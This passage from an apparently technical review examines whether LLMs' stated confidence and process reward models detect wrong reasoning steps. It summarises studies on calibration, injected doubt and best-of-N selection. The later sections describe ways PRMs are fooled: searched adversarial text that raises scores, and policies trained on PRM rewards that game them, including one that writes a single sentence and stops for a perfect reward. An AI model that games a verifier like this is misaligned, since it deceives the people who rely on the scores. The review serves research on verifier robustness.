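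The judge was fairly reliable. On 200 solutions with human labels, it located 85 of 100 errors exactly and correctly passed 97 of 100 error-free solutions. Theron also checked 30 chains by hand without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 28. If the judge placed an error one step off, it would hardly matter, because confidence was about as high on the neighbouring steps.

These were the results for on-track confidence:

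| Model | Average at first wrong step | Average in error-free chains | AUROC, same step position | Drop of 10 points or more at first wrong step | Same drop at comparable sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0.537 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.561 | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.525 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.500 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

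The AUROC compares only steps at the same position in their chains. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so off-track steps tend to come late. If steps at different positions were compared, the step number alone would reach an AUROC of about 0.7, and a score that only fell along the chain would appear to detect errors.

Large drops in Llama's confidence were a weak sign of error, about twice as common at wrong steps as at sound ones. But a system that relied on such drops to detect errors would miss more than 91% of Llama's errors and at least 98% of the other models'. The lowest on-track number in a chain also poorly predicted whether the chain went wrong, with an AUROC between 0.508 and 0.550.

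The two percentages should behave differently. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

On-track confidence should therefore fall as a chain gets longer. At the first wrong step, however, average on-track confidence was within half a point of average confidence in the step itself. The models seem to have given nearly the same number for both, without accounting for the risk of error that builds up over the chain.

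None of the four models was trained with the reinforcement learning that produces long reasoning chains, and the Phi-4 results come from only 66 faulty chains on 25 problems. Theron didn't compare stated confidence with token probabilities at the same steps, or with the model's judgment when it checks its work in a separate pass. The models may have had some internal sign of the error that their stated percentages didn't reflect.

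### Inserting doubt from outside

A model that fails to detect an error might still correct it if the step is marked as doubtful. To test this, Theron cut faulty chains just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. For comparison, Theron did the same to chains that had no errors before the cut. The full experiment produced 27,568 continuations.

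The table shows how often the models reached the right answer. The last column is the share of flagged steps that must really be wrong for the 10% tag to do more good than harm compared with the 95% tag:

| Model | After a wrong step, 95% tag | After a wrong step, 10% tag | After a sound step, 95% tag | After a sound step, 10% tag | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 35.8% |
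| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 44.6% |

Low confidence after a wrong step raised the success rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points. Measured against the models' own percentages, the gains were slightly smaller, at 1.8 to 21.5 points. This second comparison is more relevant for a system deciding whether to intervene.

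Doubt also damaged good reasoning. The largest loss came when Theron added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if on-track confidence was below 50%. Llama's success rate after sound steps then fell by 22.8 points, from 76.2% to 53.4%. If a fraction $\pi$ of flagged steps are really wrong, the average change in accuracy is

$$\pi\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} - (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{sound}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is the gain after wrong steps and $\Delta_{\text{sound}}$ is the loss after sound ones. Setting this to zero gives the break-even precision:

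$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{sound}}}{\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + \Delta_{\text{sound}}}$$

For Llama in the table, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. The calculation covers a single flag, but false alarms accumulate over a chain of steps. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and the first error is in the sixth step, it has about a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm before it reaches the error.

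The tag made the models reconsider about as often after sound steps as after wrong ones. With the instruction to re-examine, Llama showed signs of backtracking in 92.3% of continuations after wrong steps and 91.7% after sound ones. For Phi-4, the figure was 83.5% in both cases. The tag causes a model to reconsider, but determining when it should requires another source of information.

Theron concludes that difficulty detecting errors limits self-correction more than difficulty repairing them. Detection does seem to be the first obstacle, but repair was weak too. Even when a 10% tag marked the error's location and the models were told to re-examine, success rates ranged from 9.4% for Mistral to 38.5% for Phi-4. Telling them explicitly that the step contained an error worked only slightly better, with a maximum of 43.0%. A perfect detector would therefore leave most of these chains wrong without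 a better method of repair.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers one explanation for high confidence in wrong answers. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence. It learned only afterwards that it could either give the answer to a user or withhold it. Kumaran then measured how well the stated confidence predicted whether the answer was correct, and how well it predicted whether the model would give that answer to the user.

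Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Answer-token probability showed no such difference. In the four models that answered without reasoning, it also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

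This gap could appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model answered whenever its confidence exceeded 70%, confidence would perfectly predict whether it answered, but would predict correctness only as well as the estimate was accurate. To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49.

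The remainder might be a separate disposition to commit, as Kumaran argues, or a mistake in self-assessment that affects both the stated confidence and the decision. Either one makes the model stand by its answers more readily without making them more accurate. A model that accepts the step "the changes cancel" would be ready to commit to 80 and state high confidence in it.

The gap was just as large in four reasoning models and appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But answer probability is a poor comparison for these models, because their chain of thought has usually already settled the answer. Stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran had both scores. The reasoning models also withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every benchmark, so whether they commit to an answer is at least related to whether it is correct.

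Evidence from inside one model supports the behavioural results. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted whether the model would later withhold that answer, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Its AUROC for predicting correctness was only about 0.66. The prompt had not yet mentioned withholding the answer at that point. Shifting the hidden state along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed the decision, which suggests that the connection is causal.

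### More effort on wrong answers

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* tests whether models' stated confidence is better calibrated when they reason for longer. The researchers ran OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort often helped. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%.

The result was worse on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since accuracy on them is zero, calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so the models became more confident while still answering incorrectly. A system that requests more reasoning when a model reports low confidence could therefore raise that confidence without correcting the answer.

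The researchers also tried a second pass, in which a fresh session read the chain of reasoning and gave a new confidence in the original answer. On average, a neutral request made calibration slightly worse, while a request to find flaws improved it. The request to find flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share of confidence values between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. These results concern calibration and may not indicate much about how well the second pass separates right answers from wrong ones.

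Newer reasoning models show a similar weakness when confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens rather than written out by the model. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged initially correct answers with eight follow-up messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a suggestion of a wrong option. Average confidence was 93.5%, but its correlation with correctness was 0.07 and its AUROC was 0.57.

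GPT-5.1 answered correctly in about 99% of rounds, and errors that rare can keep a correlation low. But AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, and it was also close to chance. Li and colleagues then added confidence scores to the conversation, hoping to steady GPT-5.1. Its accuracy was 98.9% with random scores, 98.3% with real scores and 98.5% with no scores. The differences are small, and the real scores brought no visible benefit.

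### Exploring alternatives or writing more

In other experiments, longer reasoning improved stated confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 270 questions and controlled how many tokens it used before answering. If it stopped early, they added "Wait," to make it continue.

The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning and 0.85 with about 3,400. Average confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

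On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but barely changed accuracy (from 51% to 53%), so the improvement did not come only from better answers. Semantic entropy over ten short answers used about as many tokens and reached 0.89 on these questions. Its advantage was larger on mathematics (0.86 compared with 0.73), although the answers it scored were less accurate because the model gave them without reasoning.

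To find out where the signal came from, Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's reasoning chains to GPT-4o-mini and had it predict the final answer. The entropy of its predictions (AUROC 0.841) detected DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence (0.851). A chain that mentions several possible answers gives both models evidence of uncertainty. The researchers infer that DeepSeek has no internal estimate of confidence to report until it has explored alternatives. That inference goes too far, because probes in other models find information about correctness in hidden states, and the two scores here correlated at only 0.57.

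*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found less overconfidence with long exploratory chains than with short ones. The models had to find every timetable that met a set of constraints, or every subset of some numbers with a given sum. The paper compared stated confidence with the share of all correct solutions the model found, so "overconfidence" here means high stated confidence that an incomplete list is complete.

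On timetables, short chains had a calibration error above 78% in all three model families. Long chains had lower errors, below 10% for OpenAI's o4-mini but still above 56% for the open models. Only the Qwen3-8B comparison used the same weights for short and long chains, so differences in training may explain part of the improvement in the other two.

Guan and colleagues also tested some features of long chains separately. More rounds of reflection led to more solutions and lower confidence. Adding the sentence "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a short chain improved the answers and slightly reduced overconfidence. Raising the sampling temperature made the wording more varied but had almost no effect on overconfidence. These results suggest that considering different solutions reduces overconfidence more than random variation in the text does.

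Longer chains were also strongly related to lower confidence, but chains usually get longer both when the model explores more and when the problem is harder. The effect of "Wait," in Podolak and Verma's experiment is similarly ambiguous, because the word both adds tokens and prompts the model to reconsider. They also instructed the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence.

Length alone can't explain all the results, because extra effort made o3-mini more confident in its persistent errors, while forced reasoning made DeepSeek less confident in its wrong answers. The content of the extra text could explain the difference. In the price problem, a model could use 200 more tokens to repeat the false claim that a 25% rise and a 25% fall must cancel, or to find evidence against it by trying a starting price of 100, which rises to 125 and then falls to 93.75.

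This explanation is plausible but unproven. The experiments used different models, tasks and measures, and DeepSeek started with no reasoning, whereas o3-mini was already reasoning at low effort. A better test would use the same questions to compare reasoning chains that explore rival answers with equally long chains that elaborate on the first answer.

### Combining stated confidence with agreement

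Independent samples are another way to expose alternatives. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combined agreement with stated confidence in three open models on 17 sets of questions. For each question, they averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer, then combined it with agreement:

$$S = \lambda A + (1-\lambda)\bar{c}$$

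Here $A$ is agreement, $\bar{c}$ is the average confidence, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Almost any weight strictly between 0 and 1 worked about as well. These were the average AUROC values:

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
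| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score with two samples did better than either score alone with eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so many questions tie, and stated confidence can separate them. The second sample can reveal that the model might have reached a different answer, which a single confident chain can't show. Del and colleagues found that the two scores were least correlated when there were few samples, which is also when combining them helped most.

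Generating a second chain of reasoning was a better use of computation than having the model reread its first. Del and colleagues had the model judge its finished chain, and this worked best when the model checked whether the steps were valid. On mathematics, that check had an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.732 when the model was just asked to give a confidence number with its answer. Judging the chain by its hedging and expressions of certainty was the weakest method in all three subject areas, so a chain's tone is apparently a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

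Even one sample of stated confidence did much better in Del and colleagues' study than in Theron's experiment. Del and colleagues used reasoning models and scored final answers across whole benchmarks, where confidence can help by being lower on hard questions. Theron excluded problems that a model almost always or almost never solved. Stated confidence may therefore distinguish hard questions from easy ones without showing which attempt at a hard question went wrong, or at which step.

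The combined score also fails when the samples share a confident mistake. If two samples both give the wrong answer 80 with 95% confidence, the score is 0.975. If one of them answers 75 instead, the score falls to about 0.7, which is a useful warning.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more realistic. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) introduces a training method called CalibSFT. When the researchers averaged stated confidence over the samples that agreed with the majority answer, CalibSFT reduced calibration error from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of questions and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. The error on unfamiliar questions after training was still slightly higher than the error on familiar questions before training.

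## Process reward models

Most of the scores discussed so far come from the model that wrote the reasoning chain, so a single error in that model can produce both a false step and high confidence in it. A process reward model (PRM) is usually a separate network, so it could give "the changes cancel" a low score however high the first model's confidence was. But a PRM is trained on labelled examples, and it can miss errors unlike those in its training data.

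### What a step score measures

Some PRMs learn from human labels. PRM800K, a widely used dataset, contains about 800,000 such labels for the steps of GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the usual training target is the position of the first wrong step.

Human labels are expensive, so many PRMs learn from sampled continuations instead. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure. Researchers cut a chain after a step, have a language model complete it $N$ times, and count the $K$ completions that reach the right answer. The label is the success rate $\hat{q} = K/N$, and training adjusts the PRM's score $p$ to reduce

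$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat{q}\,\log p - (1-\hat{q})\,\log(1-p)$$

The loss for one label is lowest when $p$ equals $\hat{q}$, but the label is noisy. If the true success rate is 50%, a label based on 16 completions has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points.

Human labels and success rates can differ for the same step. "25% of 80 is 20" is true, but its success rate will be low if the model usually goes wrong afterwards. A false step can have a high success rate if the model usually corrects it later. Depending on its training labels, a PRM's score may therefore estimate whether the steps so far are correct or whether the chain will end in the right answer.

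### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a system has to combine the step scores into one number. The right rule depends on what the scores mean. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of eventual success, so the score after the last step covers the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so systems usually take the minimum over all its step scores. Other systems take the mean or multiply the scores.

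The table applies all four rules to invented scores for the price problem. The wrong chain has three steps: the price starts at 80, the changes cancel, so the price returns to 80. In the correct chain, the price rises to 100, 25% of 100 is 25, and the final price is 75.

| Chain | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, error missed | 0.99, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
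| Wrong, error caught | 0.99, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Correct | 0.97, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

If the PRM misses the false step, the wrong chain beats the correct one under every rule. If it catches the step, the minimum and the product fall to 0.05, but the last score stays at 0.95 because the final step does follow from the one before. A PRM that estimates eventual success should keep its score low after a fatal error, and the last-score rule depends on this. The product can also be low for a sound chain, since ten sound steps at 0.95 each give only 0.60.

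Process reward models often miss wrong steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compare verifiers on PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled reasoning steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but rejected only 31% of the wrong ones. GenPRM-7B, which writes out a judgement before scoring, rejected 74% of the wrong steps but accepted only 52% of the correct ones. A stricter threshold would make the Qwen model reject more wrong steps, but also more correct ones.

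Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a single error makes a solution incorrect even if many of its steps are correct. A network trained on these labels learns to give most steps a high score.

Missed errors do particular harm in best-of-N selection, where a system samples $N$ solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Agrawal and colleagues analyse a verifier that only accepts or rejects. If a share $p$ of the solutions is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, accuracy with many samples approaches

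$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If 20% of solutions are correct and the verifier accepts all of them along with half of the wrong ones, accuracy can't exceed one third, however many solutions are sampled. If the verifier instead rejected some correct solutions but never accepted a wrong one, accuracy would approach 100% with more sampling. Real PRMs give graded scores, so their limit depends on whether the very highest scores go to correct solutions.

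### Changing the style or the content

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how easily three PRMs can be misled: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They began with simple edits, which require no access to the PRM's internals. GPT-4o edited chains from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked where the errors are. The researchers checked that each edit had the intended effect and then measured how much the chain's score changed. These were the average changes on a scale from 0 to 1:

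| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | -0.01 | -0.02 |
| Use more words | -0.01 | -0.03 |
| Use fewer words | -0.01 | -0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | -0.03 | -0.02 |
| Insert a false assumption | -0.78 | -0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | -0.85 | -0.45 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | -0.32 | -0.20 |
| Remove the question | -0.07 | -0.20 |

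Style changes had almost no effect on either PRM's scores. False assumptions lowered Qwen's scores a great deal on average. Many edited chains lost nearly their whole score, but a substantial number lost almost none of it. Skywork's scores fell much less overall.

Of these edits, the false assumptions are the most like a confident wrong step, but they don't necessarily make the answer wrong. In the paper's example, the edit adds a claim that two numbers are both greater than 20 to a solution about remainders, without changing the calculation. A PRM built to detect errors should penalise the claim, but one built to estimate the chance of a correct answer needn't penalise it as much, because the answer may still be right. Some of the difference between Qwen and Skywork may therefore come from what they were built to estimate.

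The paper is also inconsistent about which PRM handles which edit better. According to its main text, Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions and Qwen mostly fails to, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen. One caption describes Qwen as missing false assumptions, despite the average drop of 0.78. These inconsistencies affect the comparison between the two PRMs but not the finding about style.

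### Consistency without correctness

In an earlier paper, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) suggested that reward models judge a solution's consistency more than its correctness. They removed or altered parts of the input to several reward models, including the two Skywork PRMs, and measured how the score of the final step changed. Removing the question changed the score least. Pairing a solution with the wrong question, changing the question's numbers, or deleting the later steps changed it more.

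They also tested whether these changes affect best-of-N selection. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from four mathematics benchmarks, and an 8-billion-parameter PRM chose among eight solutions to each:

| Input to the PRM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection, one solution | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 31.1% |
| First half of the solution only | 29.7% |
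| Solution with the wrong question | 23.2% |

Selection kept about three quarters of its benefit when the question was left out of the PRM's input. When the input included the wrong question, selection did worse than picking one solution at random.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models rely on coherence instead of understanding the problem. Their results support the claim about coherence better than the claim about understanding. A worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and goal, so a competent checker could also do fairly well without the question. The drop with a wrong question also means that the PRM compares the solution with the question when it has one. Tiwari and colleagues' averages match this pattern for Qwen, whose scores fell more with an unrelated question than with none, but not for Skywork, whose scores fell equally in both cases.

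A preference for coherence would be enough for a process reward model to accept the wrong price chain. Its steps use the numbers in the question, and each follows from the one before. Its only error is the rule that equal percentage changes cancel. But Xu and colleagues didn't insert false steps into their solutions, so their results suggest this weakness without measuring it.

### Confident phrases and extra steps

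If PRMs reward confident writing, adding words such as "clearly" to a reasoning chain should raise its score. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested this on five PRMs and 4,687 reasoning chains. To create wrong chains, they had a language model insert a plausible error into the middle of correct ones without changing the style. They then altered both correct and wrong chains by adding confident phrases, repeating earlier steps, or reordering steps, without changing the final answer.

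Confident phrases had little effect on the correlation between a PRM's score and the correctness of the answer, lowering it by at most 0.02. Adding redundant steps lowered it by up to 0.13, and reordering the steps lowered it by up to 0.15. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, redundant steps raised the score by more than a tenth on 47.6% of chains, compared with 13.9% for confident phrases.

Redundant steps can raise the score of a flawed solution when a system averages the step scores. Four steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.70. Adding four restatements scored 0.95 each raises the mean to about 0.83, although the PRM still gives the wrong step 0.1. Using the minimum step score instead would prevent this, because it would stay at 0.1.

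The correlations between PRM scores and chain correctness before any alteration are more worrying, because they were moderate at best, ranging from 0.10 to 0.43. The inserted errors were fluent and matched the surrounding style, so this is a fairly direct test of confident wrong steps, although the errors were planted rather than naturally occurring.

### Searching for text that raises the score

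Tiwari and colleagues' second test put more pressure on the PRMs. They used an automated search to find extra text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to AIME problems. The search requires the PRM's weights, which are public for all three models. The researchers developed the text on eight solutions to 2024 problems and then tried it on eight solutions to 2025 problems. These are the average scores on the 2025 solutions, with additions of 100 tokens:

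| PRM | Original solution | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The added text tripled the small model's scores on solutions the text wasn't designed for. It barely affected the larger Skywork model and failed on Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that size protects the Skywork model. They suggest that the minimum rule protects Qwen, because extra text can't raise the minimum unless it changes the worst step's score.

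Both explanations are plausible but rest on little evidence. The size comparison covers only two models from one family, the text went in a different position for Qwen, and eight solutions is a very small sample. A failed search doesn't prove that a PRM is safe, because a better search might succeed. The experiment does show that one small PRM can give a score above 0.9 to reasoning it had rated poorly, even though the reasoning was not fixed.

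### Training a model on the score

The third test required only the PRM's scores. Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. If the score measured good reasoning, the model's accuracy should have risen with the score.

With the small Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers had its solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording was therefore

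$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but this doesn't show that reasoning improved, since accuracy stayed close to zero. The model may have learned to write more elaborate solutions with the same kinds of error.

Rephrasing had a much larger effect here than in the simple edits, where it lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The two results come from PRMs of different sizes, which could explain part of the difference. But a PRM can also have biases that ordinary changes of style don't reveal and that appear only through training.

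With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no error, so a PRM that looks for errors would not mark it down. Requiring a final answer could prevent this particular failure.

AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so accuracy was unlikely to rise with any reward. A test on a model that could solve a fair share of the problems would be more informative. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) had more success training the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on easier problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, rose from 76.8% to 83.0% when the reward came from an existing type of PRM, and to 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final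 answer. Training on PRM scores can therefore improve reasoning, at least when the model can already solve many of the problems.

### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than reasoning verifiers. Their strongest evidence is that rephrasing removed 43% of one model's reward gain. Several of their other results don't fit this description.

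The PRMs ignored rephrasing but reacted when the numbers in the question changed, with Qwen's scores falling by 0.85. A fluency detector should do the opposite. The text that raised the small Skywork model's scores wasn't fluent, since the search doesn't aim for natural writing. Qwen's high score for an empty promise reflects the absence of errors more than the quality of the prose. The confident phrases in Shihab and colleagues' experiment also had little effect.

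The results better support the weaker claim that PRMs detect some errors, especially conflicts between numbers, but miss many others, and that the missed errors differ between PRMs. Training or searching against the score can then exploit these gaps. Whether a PRM accepts a confident wrong step depends more on these gaps than on the step's style. The experiments provide no evidence that fluent writing makes a PRM accept "the changes cancel". The PRM could accept the claim simply because it hasn't learned that the claim is false.

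### Estimates of success that are too high

A system may also use a PRM's score as a probability, for example to decide how many solutions to sample. The score then has to be calibrated, but Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that it often isn't. They cut reasoning chains after each step, measured how often the model that wrote the chain went on to reach the right answer, and compared this success rate with the PRM's score. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the calibration error was 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME problems, depending on which model wrote the chains. On AIME, nearly all of the squared error came from scores that were too high.

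Some of this overconfidence comes from using the score to predict success, which it wasn't designed to do. A chain can be free of errors so far and still be unlikely to succeed, because the problem is hard or the model is weak. A PRM that detects errors should still give that chain a high score. Park and colleagues point out that the chance of success also depends on which model continues the chain, and the PRM has no information about that model.

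Their repair is to retrain the PRM's output layer on measured success rates. They do this with quantile regression, which predicts a range instead of a single value. For a quantile $\beta$, a prediction $\hat{r}$ and a measured success rate $\tilde{p}$, the loss is

$$\ell_\beta = \beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde{p}-\hat{r}) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ \hat{r}-\tilde{p})$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a prediction that is 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low has a loss of 0.02. Training therefore lowers the prediction until the real success rate is below it in only about 10% of cases, which makes it a cautious estimate of the chance of success.

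The repair greatly reduced overconfidence on hard problems. For reasoning chains from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME, the calibration error fell from 0.508 to 0.069. On MATH500 it fell only from 0.110 to 0.086. A PRM could achieve much of the AIME improvement by learning that this model rarely solves such problems, without getting better at recognising a wrong step.

Park and colleagues use the calibrated estimate for instance-adaptive scaling, which samples more solutions to questions the model is less likely to get right. If each solution is correct with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent solutions are all wrong is $(1-p)^n$. To have at least one correct solution with probability $C$, the system needs

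$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

$C = 0.99$ requires 2 solutions when $p$ is 0.9 and 44 when $p$ is 0.1. If the PRM estimates $p$ at 0.9 but the true value is 0.1, the system will stop after 2 solutions, with only a 19% chance that at least one is correct.

This is close to what happened with the original scores. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for three of the six models tested, with the share of the full budget of 64 solutions in brackets:

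| Model | One solution | All 64 solutions | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (2%) | 62.2% (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (2%) | 83.7% (23%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen, 7B) | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (2%) | 85.7% (31%) |

With the original scores, the system sampled about one solution per question, so it lost the benefit of sampling several. The PRM gives these scores before the model has written any steps. A chain with no steps has no errors, which probably explains the high scores, just as it explains the perfect reward for an empty promise. With calibrated scores, the system kept most of the benefit with a quarter to a third of the compute, but on AIME it still used at least 91% of the budget.

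The method sets how many solutions to sample, but the original PRM still selects among them. If that PRM gives the wrong price chain the highest score, calibration won't change the answer. Park and colleagues measured average errors over many partial chains and did not test confident wrong steps separately.

### Predicting a whole distribution

Quantile regression predicts only the quantiles chosen before training, and its predictions can contradict each other. It might estimate that the success rate has a 10% chance of being below 0.4 but a 20% chance of being below 0.3. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) avoid this with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible. For single numbers, this mapping preserves their order, so a higher quantile never has a lower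 value. The mapping is conditional on the PRM's hidden state, so each partial chain gets its own distribution of possible success rates.

The method reduced the average Brier score of the Qwen PRM by 43.6% on MATH500 and 65.9% on AIME, while the version of quantile regression tested here reduced it by 24.7% and 46.9%. The AIME result is better evidence because the MATH500 evaluation included questions the methods had been trained on. The comparison also doesn't show which approach is better, because this version of quantile regression differed from Park and colleagues' original, which had much lower calibration errors in their own experiments.

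Ma and colleagues warn that the method depends on how well the original PRM ranks solutions. With a weaker PRM, ReasonEval-7B, it sometimes made calibration worse. For Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to MATH500 problems, for example, the Brier score rose from 0.143 to 0.216. They did not test confident wrong steps separately either. Their method could lower the score of the claim "the changes cancel" only if the PRM's hidden state for that claim already differs from its hidden state for a true one.

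Li and colleagues' method, BetaPRM, trains the PRM to report its reliability from the start. It predicts a success rate $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is higher when the PRM is surer of its prediction. The uncertainty of the score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A step with a score of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.03 if $\kappa = 99$ and 0.17 if $\kappa = 2$. The PRM is trained to assign a high probability to the observed count, such as 12 successes in 16 completions, so it learns to lower $\kappa$ where its predictions are often wrong.

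In tests on mathematics problems with images, selecting among 16 solutions with BetaPRM was on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with an ordinary PRM. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as the ordinary PRM. The extra information seems to help a system discount doubtful scores, but it can't help when a false step receives both a high score and a high concentration.

### When the verifier is unsure

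A language model prompted to judge each step can also be uncertain, and its uncertainty could warn that the verdict is wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) measure this with a score called CoT Entropy. The judge writes ten critiques of the same step, each ending in a verdict on whether the step contains an error. The method averages the probabilities of the two verdicts over the critiques $c$ and computes the entropy of the result:

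$$H = -\sum_{e\,\in\,\{\text{error},\ \text{no error}\}} \bar{p}(e)\,\log \bar{p}(e), \qquad \bar{p}(e) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c} p(e \mid c)$$

Averaging the verdict probabilities across critiques before computing the entropy avoids the problem with answer probability after a reasoning chain. Each critique can make its own verdict nearly certain, but the average still reflects any disagreement among the verdicts.

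Ye and colleagues tested CoT Entropy with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, on 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 contained an error. It separated the judge's wrong verdicts from its correct ones with an AUROC of 0.680. The best alternative, which compares the meanings of the critiques, reached 0.661. P(True) scored 0.329, which is worse than chance, so it was misleading. Withholding the least certain verdicts made the remaining ones more reliable.

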